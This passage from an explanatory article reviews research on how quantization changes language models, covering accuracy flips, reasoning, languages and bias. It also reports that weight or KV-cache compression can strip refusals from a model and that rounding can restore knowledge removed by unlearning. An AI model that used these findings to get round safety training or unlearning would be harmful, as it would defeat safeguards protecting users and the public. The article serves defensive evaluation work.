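$$0.632 \times 3.8\% = 2.4\% \text{ lost}, \qquad 0.368 \times 9.5\% = 3.5\% \text{ of wrong answers changed}.$$

A little under half of those 3.5% became correct, a gain of 1.6% of all questions. Chance would give only a third, but the right answer is often the model's second choice. Gains and losses add up to the 4.1% in the table, and the difference between them is the 0.76-point drop in accuracy.

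Perplexity is also an average and has a similar weakness. If the source gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, and a copy gives them 1/4 each, the perplexity is 4 in both cases. Dutta and colleagues compared Llama 2 13B with four quantized copies on a Wikipedia text. The log-probabilities of individual tokens had moved up and down about equally, so their average stayed nearly the same.

Answer flips can matter even when accuracy holds, depending on how the model is used. The accuracy score may be enough for someone whose questions are just like the benchmark's. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are a sign of worse free-form writing, and had GPT-4 grade the models' replies to 80 two-part prompts. Llama 2 70B's average grade fell from 7.4 out of 10 to 7.0 in the 4-bit bitsandbytes copy. Llama 2 13B's average rose from 6.5 to 6.8 with the same method, and they attribute that rise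 to noise in the grading. The larger model's drop could also be partly noise.

### Token flips per unit of total variation

Measuring answer flips requires an answer key, and publishers who report any drift usually give a KL divergence. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on llama.cpp formats, uses total variation instead. It notes that accuracy counts only the top choice and so misses shifts in the probabilities below it. Neither KL divergence nor total variation directly measures how many tokens will change.

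In a single-author preprint, Felicio measures the connection across 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and nine kinds of alteration: plain rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three kinds of pruning, the removal of whole layers, lower precision for the model's stored intermediate results, and random noise. Felicio ran the altered copies on up to five texts per model, for a total of 802 combinations of copy and text.

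The ratio of token flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the combinations. So when total variation averages 0.04, about 4% of tokens flip. This holds for averages over many tokens but not for single positions, as the close call and the clear favourite show.

A flip is mathematically impossible unless the total variation at that position is at least half the difference between the leader's and the challenger's probabilities. This is because the leader's loss and the challenger's gain must together cover that difference, and neither can exceed the total variation. The minimum is 0.025 in the close call and 0.42 for the clear favourite. A typical copy had only 16% of the flips this rule permits.

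A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to 1. Suppose only two tokens are possible at each position, and the logit gaps between them are spread evenly, with a share $\rho$ of all positions in each unit of gap. Compression changes every gap by a small amount $d$, half the time in the runner-up's favour. The top token changes where the gap was smaller than $d$ and the shift favoured the runner-up, which is a share $\rho d/2$ of positions. The same shift changes the top token's probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\,d$, which is the total variation at that position. The integral of $p(1-p)$ over all gaps from zero upwards is exactly 1/2, so the average total variation is also $\rho d/2$.

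Real text differs from this picture in two ways that largely offset each other. Large gaps are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio of flips to total variation, but tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. The ratio ranged from 1.00 on mathematics problems to 1.21 on Wikipedia text.

### Why a KL divergence is hard to compare

If the shift in the close call were half as large, the copy's probabilities would be 0.38, 0.37 and 0.25. The total variation would fall by half, from 0.04 to 0.02, but the KL divergence would fall to a quarter, from 0.0043 to 0.0011. For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, while the logit gap and the total variation grow in proportion to it. The flip rate therefore follows the square root of the KL divergence:

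$$\text{token flip rate} \approx \kappa\,\sqrt{\text{KL}}.$$

On a single model and text, one such curve fitted all nine kinds of alteration to within about 5.5%. But the factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts, so a reported KL divergence of 0.01 can mean that anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens flip.

Most of this variation arises because testers average the KL divergence over all tokens before anyone takes the square root. Suppose every token in one text has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in another text 4 tokens in 100 have 0.25 and the rest have none. Both texts average 0.01, which has a square root of 0.1. Taking the root for each token first gives an average of 0.1 for the even text and only 0.02 for the uneven one, where far fewer tokens are at risk. Mathematics solutions resemble the uneven text, since most of their tokens are nearly certain. Total variation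 avoids the problem because it involves no square root.

Felicio then checked how often each measure ranks two copies in the wrong order, with the lower value going to the copy with more token flips. The comparison leaves out pairs whose flip rates differ by less than 10%.

| The two copies differ in | Wrong order by KL divergence | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Compression only | 0.2% | 0.0% |
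| Text used for the test | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Model and text | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL divergence is a sound way to rank several files of one model on one text. It is less reliable for comparing numbers from different publishers, who may have used different texts.

The square root also makes improvements look larger in KL divergence than in token flips. Google's Gemma 3 models trained for the Q4_0 format had 29% to 57% of the KL divergence that ordinary Q4_0 rounding caused, but 55% to 77% of the token flips.

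### Where the relation fails

The square-root rule holds up to a KL divergence of about 0.25, which covers most 4-bit copies. Above that, it predicts too few flips. At two bits, where simple rounding changed 94% to 100% of tokens in the tested models, the rule fails completely. Total variation still gave the number of flips to within about 25%.

Felicio also wrote down predictions before testing eight of the models on a new text, Python code. The ratio of token flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 in all eight. The predicted $\kappa$ was off by more than 15% in five, and no model had a single KL curve that fit every kind of alteration to within 5.5%. The 5.5% limit was strict, since most of the original results would also have failed it.

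A further test used three new models and included compressed copies running on their real software (bitsandbytes, GPTQ and AWQ). In 37 of 38 cases, these copies stayed within the original range of 0.89 to 1.29. The exception was an 8-bit copy of Mistral-Nemo, at 0.85 on code. The model's median on that text was also low, at 0.91, so total variation slightly overstated the number of flips. Ten of twelve runs in FP8 produced invalid numbers, so that format remains untested. Most of the other copies simulated compression by rounding the weights and running the model at 16 bits, so GGUF files in llama.cpp have not yet been checked directly.

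Felicio tested total variation on speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model proposes several tokens and the large model keeps those that match its own choice. Using vLLM, predictions of the share of accepted tokens from total variation had average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence were off by 2.5% to 5.1% on mathematics and by about 18% to 22% on code.

### Fidelity and accuracy

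All four measures show how closely a copy follows its source, but the source is sometimes wrong, so a copy that departs from it may lose a correct answer or correct a mistake. Felicio describes two pruned copies of Gemma 3 4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same token flip rate. One had lost 33.3 points of accuracy, and the other had gained 4.8.

Nikolić and colleagues tested 28 published copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of the programming model Devstral Small 2. Across each full set, copies with a higher KL divergence tended to score lower on a range of benchmarks, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the source, the correlations shrank to 0.00 and −0.24, too weak to tell from chance. Perplexity and the share of matching top tokens gave much the same results.

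Among the Qwen copies closest to the source, KL divergence still had a correlation of 0.94 with the number of changed results, but it was almost unrelated to the share of changes that were gains. In the formula for the copy's score, it helps predict $V$ but not $f$. In badly damaged copies, most changes are losses, so a high KL divergence does go with a low score.

The team also compared a copy from ByteShape with each of five others on programming tasks that only one copy in the pair had solved. The copy with the lower KL divergence on a task was the one that had solved it 42% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that small changes matter less in code because many different programs can do the same job, while a small error in a calculation carries through to the result.

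These findings need some caution because several members of the team work at ByteShape, which publishes its own quantized models. The team also set the boundary of the "closest" group at a point where the correlation was no longer significant, so part of the result follows from the definition. Defining the group instead as copies that keep at least 99% of the source's score gave correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But when copies have almost equal scores, chance differences between benchmark runs can easily hide the small real differences between them.

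The choice of measure depends on what the copy is for. A company that wants to replace a source model it has tested with a smaller version, without repeating the tests, needs few flips, even if some would be improvements. Someone choosing a model for one task can accept many flips if the score on that task doesn't drop. In either case, an average score doesn't show whether the changes fall mainly on one ability or on the requests that the model refuses.

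## Changes in knowledge, reasoning, refusals and bias

A copy with four or eight bits per weight usually scores close to its source on general tests. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports losses of 1% to 4% in most cases at both bit widths. A few copies lost far more, with no obvious pattern. A 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B scored 14% lower on a toxicity test, and an 8-bit copy of the small model Phi-2 scored 17% lower on a test of telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones.

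Compressed models with more bits aren't always more accurate. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B found the right information in 95.3% of cases at 16 bits, 92.1% at four bits and only 65.1% at eight. A reasoning model based on Llama 70B fell from 94.8% to 11.2% at eight bits. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.1 70B did better than the 8-bit copy despite being less precise, so the cause is probably the particular 8-bit method or the software that ran it.

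Compression can also make a model's answers less stable without lowering its accuracy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested two small models on multiple-choice questions with the options in different orders. The models were at least as accurate at six bits as at 16, but the share of answers that changed with the order of the options rose with every bit removed. Averaging predictions over four orders raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.3 points at 16 bits and by 12.6 points at four bits.

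### Rare words

Rounding might first damage what a model saw least often in training. Singh and colleagues tested this with their 429 rare words, such as "pusillanimous" and "recondite", on 27 models with 0.35 to 14 billion parameters. They tested most of the models at every level from 16 bits down to Q2_K.

Each model had to write three sentences containing each word and define the word in one sentence. A sentence counted as a success if it contained the word, even if it made no sense. A program compared each definition with a list of about seven synonyms. To check the program, two other language models graded all 98,409 definitions, and each agreed with a human reviewer on 62 of 65 sampled definitions.

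| Model | Parameters | Used the word, source → Q2_K | Defined the word, source → Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H 1B | 1.0 billion | 91% → 89% | 84% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 78% → 53% | 87% → 29% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 billion | 96% → 92% | 89% → 77% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 94% → 59% | 91% → 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | 95% → 91% | 90% → 87% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 9.2 billion | 99% → 98% | 89% → 87% |

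At 16 bits, Granite 4.0 H 1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The Q2_K copy's answer was that "dirge" wasn't an official English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". It still used the word in fluent sentences, including one about a group who decided to "take a dirge through Europe", so a reader who doesn't know the word might not notice anything wrong.

Every model under two billion parameters lost between 20% and 67% of its correct definitions at its lowest tested quantization level. Most models with three billion or more kept at least 86% of theirs, except Phi-4-mini and the three Q2_K files that failed completely. How well models retained definitions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with model size but only 0.12 with the size of the tokenizer's vocabulary, so storing a rare word as a single token does not clearly protect its definition.

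All eight models under two billion parameters lost a larger share of their correct definitions for rare words than for common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. In Granite 4.0 H 350M, the smallest model, 3-bit rounding (Q3_K_M) removed 47.3% of the correct definitions of rare words and 2.9% of those of common words.

At Q4_K_M, no model with a billion or more parameters lost a significant number of definitions. Two of the three smaller models did, losing 7.6% and 12.5%. With the slightly smaller Q4_K_S files, three of the larger models lost 3% to 6%. At three bits, 22 of the 51 files tested showed a significant loss, and 12 of those were Q3_K_S, the smallest type.

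Perplexity rose in damaged copies but was a poor measure of how many correct definitions they had lost. At Q2_K, it increased by 47.6% in Granite 4.0 H 1B and by 44.7% in Qwen2.5 7B, but the Granite copy lost 43.6% of its correct definitions and the Qwen copy lost only 3.6%.

A fact's rarity may matter less in larger models. Singh and colleagues cite a study of models with eight to nine billion parameters in which accuracy fell more on questions about well-known subjects than on questions about obscure ones. Fewer bits also don't always mean worse recall. In *OWL* (2025), which tests how well models recall passages from books in several languages, a 4-bit copy of a Llama 3.1 model lost at most 2.5 points at filling in missing names, and a quantized copy of the same model with more bits did worse.

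### Reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and rounding can change both the answer and how much the model writes. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, measured both effects on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming, science and other multi-step problems, and compared them with three general tests. If $\ell$ is the average length of the source's chains of thought and $\ell_q$ that of the copy's, the extra text is

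$$\frac{\ell_q - \ell}{\ell} \times 100\%.$$

The table gives average accuracy and extra text for two of the three models. Results for the third, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, are harder to interpret because a formatting mismatch gave it a score of zero on one of the programming tests.

| Version | Qwen3-4B reasoning | Qwen3-4B general | Qwen3-4B extra text | Qwen3-30B reasoning | Qwen3-30B general | Qwen3-30B extra text |
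|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 72.5% | 63.7% | | 74.8% | 73.0% | |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 61.2% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 75.6% | 72.3% | 43.0% |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 71.6% | 60.7% | 12.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% | 3.7% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 73.2% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% | 14.4% |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 67.1% | 61.0% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 71.3% | 19.0% |
| 3-bit, AWQ | 45.7% | 60.3% | 276.1% | 68.4% | 68.7% | 32.8% |

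With calibration, 4-bit copies of both models kept nearly all of their reasoning accuracy. The 3-bit AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B lost 26.8 points on reasoning but only 3.3 on the general tests, so someone who ran only the general tests would have missed most of the damage. The larger model lost less accuracy at three bits. Singh and colleagues cite another study with the same pattern, in which a 14-billion-parameter model kept its score of 89% on school mathematics from Q5_K to Q3_K, while a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 59.1% to 46.5%.

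Longer answers can cancel the time saved by quantization. A copy that generates tokens 1.3 times as fast as its source but needs 30% more of them takes just as long to answer. Lian and colleagues found that a 4-bit kernel (the GPU routine that does the multiplication) generated tokens 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version. Yet Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds to complete one benchmark at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits.

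The samples were small, with 100 questions from most benchmarks and 30 from the AIME mathematics competition, where each question is worth 3.3 points, so differences of a point or two in the averages mean little. The largest losses are harder to attribute to chance. On AIME, Qwen3-4B solved 23 of the 30 problems at 16 bits, 15 with plain 4-bit rounding and 6 with 3-bit AWQ.

### Long inputs and other languages

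Some losses show up on long inputs but not in short tests. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. In some tasks, the model had to find a piece of information hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of text. In others, it had to check claims about whole novels or write biographies and stories.

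On average across all tasks, the two 8-bit methods lost less than one percentage point. At four bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and the bitsandbytes library's NF4 format 6.9. Losses grew with input length and averaged up to 23 points at 128,000 tokens.

The averages don't show how widely the models differed. In the multilingual retrieval test, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen2.5 72B gained 0.6 with the same method. Even an 8-bit GPTQ copy of Llama 3.1 70B lost 11.1 points on the questions about novels.

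Quantization had less effect on long answers. The 4-bit copies scored 1.3 to 2.1 points lower on the accuracy of the biographies they wrote, mostly because more of their replies contained nothing that could be checked. Such replies made up 29% of Llama 3.1 70B's output at 16 bits and 52% with NF4. The AWQ and GPTQ copies did about as well as their sources at writing stories that met a list of requirements.

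The multilingual test covered 26 languages. With the three 4-bit methods, accuracy in English fell by 2.1 to 4.6 points. With NF4, it fell by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 points in languages with few Wikipedia articles, such as Swahili and Tamil. With AWQ, accuracy in this last group fell by 4.7 points. The 8-bit copies stayed within two points of their sources in every group.

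Rounding to three bits can hurt some languages much more. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) calibrated a 3-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B on English text and compared its perplexity with the source's:

| Language | Perplexity relative to the source |
|---|---|
| English | 1.35 times |
| Japanese | 3.04 times |
| Korean | 3.49 times |
| Arabic | 4.37 times |

Performance in French and Spanish fell only slightly more than in English. This suggests that languages in other scripts are at greater risk, but Mekala and colleagues found no consistent effect of script at four bits. GPTQ harmed languages in non-Latin scripts slightly more, while NF4 harmed those in Latin script more. The difference may come from the lower bit width or from the English calibration text.

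Automatic tests may understate how much compression harms models in languages other than English. In a 2024 study cited by Singh and colleagues, performance in Japanese fell by an average of 1.7% on benchmarks, but by 16.0% when people rated the models' answers to realistic requests.

### Refusals

Chat models learn to decline harmful requests late in training. A quantized copy may lose some of this behaviour while its other answers look as good as before. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked for such cases by comparing 45 quantized copies of six models with higher-precision versions. The models had up to about seven billion parameters.

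Kadadekar measured quality mainly by how closely a model's answers matched reference texts. A copy had a hidden loss if its quality score fell by no more than 2 points, or rose, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies met this definition. Another, a Q2_K file of Mistral 7B, missed it because its quality score fell by 2.1 points.

| Format | Copies tested | Hidden losses | Largest change in refusal rate, up or down |
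|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 points |

The last column is based on another language model's judgement of the replies, while the hidden losses come from a separate refusal score. On that score, the nine copies lost between 12 and 68 points. The largest loss was in a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, whose quality score had risen by 8.5 points.

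An 8-point gain from rounding is odd, and suggests that similarity to a reference text is a poor measure of quality. The study therefore shows that these scores can't replace a test of refusals, but not that a model can lose its refusals and keep all its abilities. Kadadekar also had Claude Sonnet 4 re-judge 11,470 of the replies. Its verdicts matched the original judge's on 89.9% of them and changed none of the ten classifications, but no human checked either judge.

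Other audits disagree about the direction of the effect. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites some studies that found little change at four bits and others that found models refused more often. An audit of 66 quantized copies found that no quantization method was consistently the safest.

To find the reason, Kaya studied three chat models with three to four billion parameters. Kaya set the main tests before collecting the data and compared each copy with its source on the same requests. In one test, Kaya controlled how the model's reply began, and in the other, the model wrote the whole reply.

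| 4-bit copy | Change in harmful replies, controlled opening | Change in compliance, free opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only Qwen2.5-3B's rise and Llama's fall were statistically significant. The measured rise is probably an underestimate, because Kaya estimated it at 19.4 points by reading a sample of replies, though with a wide margin of error (6.0 to 33.4).

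Llama's copy did not become better at recognizing harm, and it refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests worded like harmful ones. Its refusal rate on plainly worded safe requests hardly changed. The Qwen copies tended to refuse fewer harmless requests than their sources did.

Individual replies changed far more often than the rates did. Even at eight bits, the judge's verdict changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of requests, although no rate moved by more than 1.2 points in the controlled test. Most of these changes cancelled out, as with answer flips on benchmarks, so one changed reply is weak evidence of damage.

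### Rounding error compared with random error

Refusals might simply be fragile, so that any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would change them in the same way. To test this, Kaya altered the 16-bit weights by the same amount in different patterns. If $W$ is a weight matrix and $\hat{W}$ its rounded version, the rounding error is

$$E = \hat{W} - W.$$

In the earlier example of 4-bit rounding, the weight 0.12 became 0.114, an error of −0.006. A "mirror" copy subtracts the errors from the original weights ($W - E$), which reverses every error and turns 0.12 into 0.126. Three other copies shuffle the errors among the weights in each group, and three more replace the errors with random numbers of the same overall size. The table shows how Qwen2.5-3B changed in the test with a controlled opening and how Llama 3.2 3B changed in the test with a free opening.

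| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama 3.2 3B, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, plain rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Average of six random copies | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Mirror copy | −3.0 points | +3.7 points |
| 4-bit, AWQ | +4.8 points | +1.0 points |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 points | +2.5 points |
| 8-bit | +0.7 points | −1.3 points |

The random copies had errors of the same size but did not shift on average, so the size of the error alone does not explain the 4-bit copy's shift. Reversing the rounding error reversed the direction of both changes, though neither reversed result was significant on its own. When Kaya scaled the error, the changes grew roughly in proportion. At half the real error, Llama was 5.8 points less compliant, although the likelihood it assigned to ordinary text had barely changed.

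The direction of the change therefore depends on which weights the rounding changes and whether it raises or lowers them. Some random copies of Llama also changed considerably, with results from −7.3 to +6.5 points, so this doesn't show that rounding affects refusals in particular. The random copies averaged near zero because they changed in both directions, but a user has only one copy, which may have changed much more than the average. Six random copies are too few to show how unusual a change of −10.3 points is.

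This would explain why audits disagree, since each quantization method produces its own errors. The number of bits doesn't determine the outcome. Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model, while another 4-bit format with the same average of 5.00 bits per weight raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies by 4.1 points. All these results come from small models, and Kaya made the Q4_K_M files without an importance matrix.

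Measurements inside the model have not predicted which copies change behaviour. Earlier research found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's internal features. Kadadekar found this direction almost unchanged in every copy tested for it, including copies that had lost most of their refusals. In Kaya's study, rounding moved the features along this direction as expected, even in some copies whose behaviour stayed the same.

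*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring whether a model recognizes danger before it writes its first token. A compressed copy could comply with a harmful request because it fails to recognize the danger, or it could recognize the danger and comply anyway. These are different faults, and the replies alone can't distinguish them.

### Bias

Fairness tests often include questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer. A passage might mention an older and a younger person, followed by a question about which of them is forgetful. The right answer is "unknown" because the passage gives no evidence either way. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, put 12,148 such questions to three models at five levels of precision, five times each.

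They then took the questions for which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotyped answer, and counted those for which a copy chose it at least once in five attempts:

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Rise in perplexity at 4 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
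| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |

Between 6% and 21% of the previously unbiased questions became biased at three bits. One stereotyped answer in five is a low threshold, and the program chose tokens with some randomness, so a second run of the 16-bit model would probably have produced a few biased cases too. The 8-bit results suggest that such chance cases make up less than 1% of the questions.

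At three bits, perplexity rose by at least 10% in every model, so it does reflect the damage. But it ranks the models poorly by how much damage they suffered. Mistral's perplexity rose least, yet its share of newly biased questions was almost three times Qwen's.

In Rath and Maliakkal's averages, "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1% as precision dropped from 16 bits to three, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which named the other person, must then have risen from 6.1% to 12.7%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that compression brings back stereotypes from the training text. But because stereotyped and opposite answers rose almost equally, the averages also fit a simpler explanation, that the compressed copies became worse at withholding judgement without favouring the stereotype more.

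On questions where the 16-bit model had always tended towards the stereotype, the 3-bit copies chose it less often. Singh and colleagues cite a test of 50 quantized models in which up to 21% of individual responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same.

### The KV cache

The program that runs a model can change the model's behaviour without altering the model file. As it generates text, the program stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer. This KV cache lets the model refer back to earlier text without processing it again. The cache grows with the length of the conversation, so many programs can store it in fewer bits. This setting is in the program, not the model file, so two people with identical files may get different refusals.

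Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and left their weights at 16 bits. They counted the share of the original refusals that turned into compliance:

| Model | Bits in the cache | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 90.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2 | 58.1% |
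| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | 91.8% |

Mistral's perplexity rose by only 3% at four bits. Qwen's losses began at six bits and would have been easy to spot, because its perplexity rose about 1,800-fold. Larger models were also affected. Qwen2.5-72B lost 98.4% of its refusals at two bits.

The measure counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so random changes in both directions would raise it even if the overall refusal rate stayed the same. Random changes can't account for figures as high as 90%, but they make small figures uncertain.

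Quantizing a model to two bits can make it worse both at answering safe requests and at refusing unsafe ones. The share of safe requests that Yi-1.5-9B refused rose from 2.0% to 85.2%, yet it complied with 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before quantization. Measuring only how often it refused would have missed the second problem and made the model look very cautious.

Most of these tests simulated the compression, but Xu and colleagues also used an ordinary setting of the vLLM server program. Storing Qwen's cache in an 8-bit floating-point format with two fraction bits turned 30.3% of refusals into compliance. The figure was 7.1% with three fraction bits and 0.2% with simulated 8-bit rounding to evenly spaced values.

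The proposed explanation resembles the problem of outliers among weights. Each position in a key or value vector is a channel, and a few channels have much larger values than the rest. Suppose one channel runs from −10 to 10 and another from −0.5 to 0.5. A shared 4-bit grid has 15 steps of 1.33, so all the values in the smaller channel fall within a single step. If refusals depend on the smaller channel, they disappear. A separate 4-bit grid for that channel would have steps of 0.067.

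For channels that matter to refusals, the reduction in average squared error from using separate grids is

$$1 - \frac{\overline{R_S^2}}{R^2},$$

where $R$ is the widest range of any channel and $\overline{R_S^2}$ the average squared range of the channels in question. In the example, the ranges are 20 and 1, so the reduction is $1 - 1/400$, or 99.75%. If refusals depend on the widest channels themselves, separate grids gain almost nothing.

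The repair therefore depends on the model. Xu and colleagues first compress one layer at a time to find where compression removes refusals, then test whether separate grids help there. Depending on the result, they use a separate grid for every 64 channels, keep the most sensitive layers at 16 bits, or do both. The procedure takes about 35 minutes of GPU time. It recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals, usually increased memory use by at most 7%, and slowed the model by less than 1%.

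### Knowledge removed by unlearning

Unlearning trains a finished model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book or information useful for making weapons. Developers often change the weights very little to preserve the model's other abilities, so rounding the weights to 4 bits can undo the change. For example, suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.120 to 0.125. If weights are rounded to multiples of 0.0571, both values become 0.114, and the 4-bit copies made before and after unlearning store the same number.

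*QUAIL* (2026) describes the danger as greatest when most weights move by less than half the step between grid values. Some weights will still round to a different value. A shift of 0.005 would change the rounded value of about one weight in eleven, if the weights are spread evenly over the step. The two rounded models are very similar but not identical.

A 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues first reported that quantization can restore knowledge a model was made to forget. According to *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025), the study found that models retained up to four times as much of this knowledge after quantization. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) found some recovery with every gradient-based unlearning method it tested (those that adjust the weights as in ordinary training), with gaps of 0.06 to 0.07 between the 16-bit and quantized scores.

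Some unlearning methods seemed to withstand quantization, but they had removed little knowledge to begin with. In 94 experiments with methods other than its own, *Forgetting That Sticks* measured an average drop of only 1.6 points on questions about the material to be removed. The paper proposes concentrating the change in the parts of the model that hold the knowledge. If a change of the same overall size is confined to a hundredth of the weights, each of those weights moves ten times as far ($\sqrt{100}$) and is more likely to round to a different value when the model is quantized.

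Several newer methods kept most of their effect at four bits, at least in their developers' own tests:

- *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at eight or four bits, though the 4-bit copies lost some general ability.
- *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that its models still reproduced little of the removed news articles and books.
- *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) widened the gap between retained and forgotten knowledge by up to 8.0% compared with an earlier method, SURE.

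*LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* also tested whether rounding reverses its own unlearning method. Four-bit rounding restored a little of the removed knowledge in Llama 2 7B, made no difference in Gemma 7B and made Qwen2 7B forget more. Eight-bit rounding was not an effective way to recover the knowledge.

Quantization can change scores even on unrelated questions, so a higher score on removed material doesn't prove that the removed knowledge has returned. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore counts a gain on that material as recovery only if scores on a matched set of control questions did not rise by a similar amount.

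### Repairs for rounded weights

Ordinary calibration doesn't reliably protect refusals. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies Kadadekar tested had hidden losses in refusals. Kadadekar mentions but doesn't test two methods designed to preserve safety. One adds a safety-related objective to calibration, and the other restores refusals during quantization.

Storing the weights a little more precisely may not be enough to prevent a rise in harmful replies. In Kaya's study, smaller blocks reduced the rise for Qwen2.5-3B from 6.2 to 4.1 points, but when some tensors were given six bits, the rise was 8.0 points. Using eight bits throughout removed the significant changes but nearly doubles the file size.

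The evidence is better for repairs to reasoning. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) trained models further while simulating the rounding, then compared them with GPTQ copies at the same bit width:

| Model and bit width | Test | GPTQ | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 3 bits | Average of several reasoning tests | 12.6% | 31.7% |
| R1-Qwen-1.5B, 2 bits | MATH-500 | 3.7% | 55.0% |
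| Qwen3-4B, 2 bits | MATH-500 | 4.8% | 78.3% |

The trained copies still scored below their sources. At three bits, Qwen3-4B's average remained 8.25 points below its 16-bit score. Lian and colleagues also found such training more promising than changing the prompt or the way the program picks tokens. Those changes did not reliably shorten the extra reasoning without lowering accuracy. These tests measured reasoning, so they don't show whether further training restores refusals or disturbs them again.

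Smaller corrections can reduce the harm quantization does in languages other than English. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* leaves the 3-bit weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers for each language. This removed 70% to 83% of the perplexity that quantization had added in Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, and 36% to 54% in French and Spanish, where quantization had added less. A single correction shared by all the languages worked about as well on average. Separate corrections did 3 to 9 points better for the languages least like English, but 16 points worse for French.

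## File hashes and signatures

Copies of the same model can differ widely in how they reason and which requests they refuse, so a test result is useful only to someone who has the same file as the tester. A cryptographic hash can show whether two people have the same file, and a digital signature can also show who released it.

### How a hash and a signature work

The hashes that help repositories find duplicate files can also show whether a file has changed. SHA-256, which is commonly used for models, produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any length, and programs display it as 64 hexadecimal digits. The words "Hello" and "hello" differ by one bit when stored as plain text, but their SHA-256 hashes begin with 185f8db3 and 2cf24dba. Two different files could in principle have the same SHA-256 hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair.

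If a tester publishes a file's hash, users can hash their own copy and compare. This only works if the published hash is genuine. An attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually also replace the hash next to it.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys to let users detect a replaced file. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models, describes the procedure. The signer hashes the content and signs the hash with the private key. The user hashes the content again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches the new hash. An attacker can still replace the file, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key. The user needs to know that the public key belongs to the publisher.

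### Signing a whole repository

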